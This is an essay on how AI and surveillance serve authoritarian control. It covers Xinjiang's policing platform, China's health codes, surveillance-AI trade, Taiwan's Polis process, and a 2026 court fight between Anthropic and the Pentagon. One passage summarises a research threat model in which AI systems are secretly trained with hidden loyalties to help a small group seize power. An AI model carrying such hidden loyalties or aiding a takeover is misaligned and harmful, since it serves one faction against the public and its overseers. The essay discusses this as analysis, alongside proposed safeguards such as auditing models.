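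According to leaked police bulletins obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the platform produced 24,412 names in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to camps and formally arrested 706. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, as The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports. Their instructions were to detain anyone they could not clear of suspicion, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication" and said the camps were vocational centers that had ended terrorism in the region. Specialists who examined the documents for ICIJ judged them genuine.

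Human Rights Watch (2020) analyzed another leaked file, which lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and the reasons for their detention. The platform had apparently flagged these people, and the great majority seem to have done nothing illegal or violent. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from her sister's foreign number. Other reasons included repeatedly switching off a phone and being "born after the 1980s". Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse even these people of any violent act. Police searches of phones were similarly broad. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared files from about 1,400 phones in Urumqi, the regional capital, with a police list of suspicious files, and found that 57% of the matches were common Islamic religious material.

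Nearly all these people were false positives by an ordinary definition of a terrorist, but many may not have been by the government's. If its aim was to change how Uyghurs live and worship, it wanted to find people who studied the Quran without permission. A regime that defines its target broadly enough will have few false positives, and the base-rate problem mostly disappears because the people it is looking for are no longer rare.

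The authorities needed an enormous number of people to control residents using the platform's lists. From 2014 they sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, and later required some of these officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. The authorities also built police stations on street corners and checkpoints throughout the region. In Urumqi, state workers and civilians reported on others through a separate app. The Xinjiang Documentation Project holds material from more than 400,000 of the resulting police reports, which The Intercept (2021) obtained in a larger leak. The government relies on people to monitor others outside Xinjiang too. The political scientist Minxin Pei told WBUR (2024) that its most valuable surveillance system is a network of 16 million citizen informants, more than 1% of China's population.

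Some of this human work was poor. A Xinjiang official told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas had led officers to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbors. Later, officers tired of checking so many alerts asked leading questions and filled in the answers that would close the case, and these false answers went back into the platform. The system collected bad information, as Farrell would expect, but by then residents had seen their neighbors disappear and had good reason to obey.

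Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that an autocracy can use data to organize repression, but it doesn't show how much AI added. Guards, camps and house searches would have frightened people without any software. The most plausible contribution of the technology was to make restrictions on movement selective. Human Rights Watch compares these restrictions with those under Mao Zedong, when people had to stay where they were registered. Checkpoints connected to a database let the authorities bring back similar control for some people while allowing others to travel to work, as the economy needed them to.

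### Health codes and mass protests

China has no national social credit score for citizens, although many foreigners believe it uses one to control people. Some cities have experimented with points systems, however. Researchers who have read the regulations, such as Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Vincent Brussee, who has written a book on the subject, describe social credit as a collection of separate blacklists and records, many of which track whether companies follow ordinary rules. The Supreme People's Court runs the best-known blacklist, which names people who have not obeyed court judgments, often about debts. Human Rights Watch checked nearly 200 identity numbers from the Aksu list against this blacklist and found only two matches, which suggests that social credit had little to do with who went to the camps.

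The health codes of the COVID-19 pandemic were closer to the popular idea of social credit. An app showed each person a green, yellow or red code, which could affect whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some healthy people had to quarantine because of their codes, with no clear explanation and no practical way to appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, depositors planned to travel there to protest and get their money back. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them.

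The Henan officials knew who the depositors were, so they didn't have to predict anything. They could use the app to stop particular people without sending police to their doors. This was a powerful means of control that hardly depended on AI. But people also learned from it that a red code might have nothing to do with their health.

In November 2022, anger at the lockdowns led to the blank-paper ("White Paper") protests, which spread to several cities despite heavy censorship and surveillance. On December 7, the government announced the largest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until the innocent people it punishes rebel, then suddenly loosens it.

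The case fits their theory only in part. Much of the anger came from lockdowns that confined everyone in a neighborhood, rather than from a system that had picked out the wrong people. The restrictions were also damaging the economy, which gave the government another reason to end them. Still, surveillance that was good at finding individuals worked poorly against crowds in many places at once. Once the crowds had gone home, the authorities could deal with individuals again, and they detained or pressured some of the participants.

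People study protests like these because surveillance failed to prevent them, so they are poor evidence of how often it works. If fear of the cameras keeps people from organizing a protest, there is no protest to study. The comparison of prefectures in *AI-tocracy* is better evidence of what surveillance prevents, though the protests do show that it can't prevent everything.

Iran is the clearest example of such a failure. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed the cameras that detect women without a hijab, but many women continued to go without one. In January 2026, by Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. The government survived by having its forces and foreign militias fire on them, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people. Cameras built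 to enforce a dress code were never likely to stop an uprising, so this case is weak evidence about systems that target organizers. But the government still depended on people who could have refused its orders, rather than on the machines Harari worried about in 2018, which never refuse.

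## Which governments and companies gain from AI-enabled control

The Iranian government survived in January 2026 because enough armed men obeyed it. Other governments have fallen when their security forces did not obey. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through the East German city of Leipzig, and the police and soldiers waiting for them let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

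Autocrats have even more to fear from their own generals and officials. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings brought down about a tenth.

AI could help an autocrat by doing the work of people who might refuse orders, leak files or desert, even if it gave him no new information about his citizens. This would work without the giant database Harari describes, but only if AI obeys its masters, as he assumed in 2018.

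### Machines in place of soldiers and officials

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that most people will refuse to be too cruel. He says AI could remove that limit. He imagines swarms of armed drones, software that reads everyone's messages, propaganda tailored to each person, and AI that advises the ruler on strategy. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about AI companies, including his own, and democracies that lead in AI.

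In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and democracies to rule out mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people. The chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he has a commercial interest in them.

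In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought examined how a small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. An engineer or executive at an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him, and the army might then buy them. A company could also keep its most capable system to itself, giving it planning and hacking abilities that nobody else could match. Davidson and his coauthors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to check it for hidden loyalties.

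Elected leaders may gain more from AI-enabled control than established dictators, who have already filled the police with loyal people. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, where lawmakers voted within hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders halfheartedly. Machines that followed his orders might have kept the lawmakers out.

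Rulers probably could not do without people. Even the authorities in Xinjiang needed a huge number of officials to watch residents. Software can now read messages and sort files, but arresting somebody still takes police officers. A ruler who automated his police would have fewer people to fear, but each of them could do more damage, because he would depend on engineers to maintain the machines and on supplies of chips and electricity.

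Opponents of authoritarian governments can use AI too. After Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, a group of news outlets used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that the government couldn't identify and arrest their journalists. This protects journalists, but a government that controls the telephone network can cut off its opponents' access to such tools while keeping its own.

### Who buys surveillance technology, and when

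Nobody has yet measured how much AI has replaced soldiers or officials across countries, but economists have studied who buys facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. They started with the sources for a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news coverage for more deals, and a person checked each one. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies 215.

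Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy bought surveillance AI 18.2 times over the period, compared with 8.5 times for the average autocracy or weak democracy. But mature democracies tend to be richer. Once the economists adjusted for the size of each economy and its distance from the seller, the two groups were almost equally likely to buy surveillance AI from a given country, although autocracies and weak democracies were less likely to buy other advanced technology, such as robots. When the economists write that these regimes are more likely to import surveillance AI, they mean relative to their other high-tech imports.

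China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its sales of other advanced technology. American sales showed no such difference. Chinese aid did not explain the difference. American companies' refusal to sell did not explain it either, because the difference already existed before 2018, when Microsoft became the first of three American companies to announce restrictions.

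Autocracies and weak democracies tend to buy AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a deal that year rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the two years before, so these governments do not seem to have been stocking up in advance. Mature democracies did not buy more AI from China during unrest, and autocracies did not buy more from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that some governments respond to protest by buying whatever may help them control it.

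Beraja and colleagues found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell more between the mid-2000s and around 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They measured election quality with an index that includes harassment of the opposition and media bias. Some of the decline could have come before the purchases, but they found a similar relationship when they looked only at the two years after a purchase. They do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. A government that has decided to tighten its control may both buy surveillance AI and rig elections.

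Autocracies and weak democracies that bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest saw their elections get worse by about as much as those that bought from China, although the estimate for American sales is much less certain. Mature democracies that bought from China showed no consistent decline in election quality. The buyer's politics therefore seem to matter more than the seller's, though China sells far more often to governments facing unrest.

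### Choosing what to build

Chinese companies had this technology to sell partly because Chinese police had paid them to develop it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the direction of technology is always a choice like this, usually made by people with power. In medieval England, for example, better mills and farming methods raised output, but landowners and the church took most of the gain because peasants had little bargaining power. On this view, AI helps with surveillance because governments and companies have spent so much on making it good at that, not because the technology inherently favors dictatorship.

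Acemoglu and Johnson apply the same argument to companies. An employer can use software to time a warehouse worker's every task or to replace the worker, and either use makes it harder for workers to strike for better pay. They think companies should put more effort into tools that make workers more useful, such as software that helps a nurse or an electrician solve harder problems. In their account, the "useless class" that Harari fears could result from particular investments, which taxes and regulation could change.

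Competition makes it hard for companies and governments to abandon AI tools for monitoring and surveillance. A company that gives up a profitable way of monitoring workers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that stops developing surveillance software can't stop other governments from buying it elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore rely on laws and organized workers rather than on the good intentions of executives.

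*Plurality* (2024), by the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that democracies have neglected technology that helps people cooperate despite their disagreements, and should build it. The security expert Bruce Schneier has warned that AI makes mass spying easier, because software can now listen to and summarize conversations that once needed a human listener. But *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), which he wrote with the data scientist Nathan Sanders, argues that AI magnifies the power of whoever uses it, so democracies should develop public models that no company controls.

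In 2015, when taxi drivers in Taiwan were protesting against Uber, a group of volunteer programmers worked with the government to put the dispute to the public through Polis, an online discussion tool. Participants wrote short statements and voted on one another's, but could not reply to them, which left little room for insults. Machine learning then grouped people who voted alike and highlighted the statements that had support in every group. Supporters and opponents of Uber disagreed sharply at first, but most of them wanted passengers to be insured and drivers to be properly licensed.

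The government used these points of agreement in new rules that let taxis take bookings through apps. Uber did not accept the outcome at first. It suspended its service in February 2017 after the government raised its fines, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies. The process helped produce a workable law, but the government needed the threat of large fines to make a powerful company follow it.

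This is a good example of the feedback that Farrell and his coauthors think gives democracies an advantage. An autocracy could run the same software and might get honest answers about taxis, but not about whether its leader should resign. The case is weaker evidence about surveillance or the concentration of power. Only a small share of Taiwan's people took part, and the government was free to ignore their advice, which officials are less likely to follow when it would limit their own power.

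### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. government and Anthropic have been fighting in court over such limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.

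Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. These records used to be of limited use because nobody had time to study millions of people. AI could combine them into a profile of almost everyone, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent this.

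On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

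The administration has a serious democratic argument. Americans elected the president, not Amodei, and if a company can decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, it has some of the unaccountable power that Davidson and his coauthors fear. But Anthropic's limits were only contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed, the Pentagon was free to choose a different one, so it could have avoided Anthropic's limits without punishing the company.

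The courts have disagreed about the punishment. On August 27, 2026, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that Hegseth had misused the law behind one of his designations. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations.

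The majority's reasoning could affect other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the judges thought this enough to create a risk, even with good intentions. Every developer trains its models, so an official who wanted to punish another developer could make much the same argument. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

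On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive.

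These rulings concern the treatment of a supplier, not a program of mass surveillance. They show that a company can sue an American administration and partly win, which a Chinese company could hardly expect to do against the Communist Party. But the courts were slow compared with the Pentagon, which gave Anthropic three days. According to Clearinghouse, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to interfere with military purchasing during a war. A limit on surveilling Americans that depends on one company's contract also lasts only as long as the government keeps buying from that company.

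### A race between democracies and autocracies

Amodei still wants democracies to have the most powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, and proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead, partly by limiting its rivals' access to chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote in The Washington Post the same year that either the United States and its allies would shape AI, or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their power. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, though the plan focuses more on economic and military dominance than on democracy.

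Amodei and Altman share Harari's view that AI could decide the contest between political systems, but where he thinks dictatorships have an advantage, they expect AI to strengthen whichever side leads. Their best argument is that if China gained a large lead in AI-controlled weapons, good elections and free newspapers might not protect the democracies that fell behind. Export controls on chips are one of the few ways to prevent that.

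Critics reply that the race can worsen its own dangers. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, argued in 2018 that even talk of a race encourages developers to neglect safety and makes governments more hostile. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has said that American technology companies cite competition with China to argue against regulation at home. The framing also implies that a democracy's lead benefits its citizens, although the designation of Anthropic came from an elected government, and American companies sell surveillance technology to autocracies too.

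Amodei accepts part of this criticism, and his 2026 essay calls for strict limits on what democracies do with AI. He argues that keeping chips from China would give democracies time to develop powerful AI more carefully. Whether they do so depends on how American companies use the time, and those companies are also racing one another.
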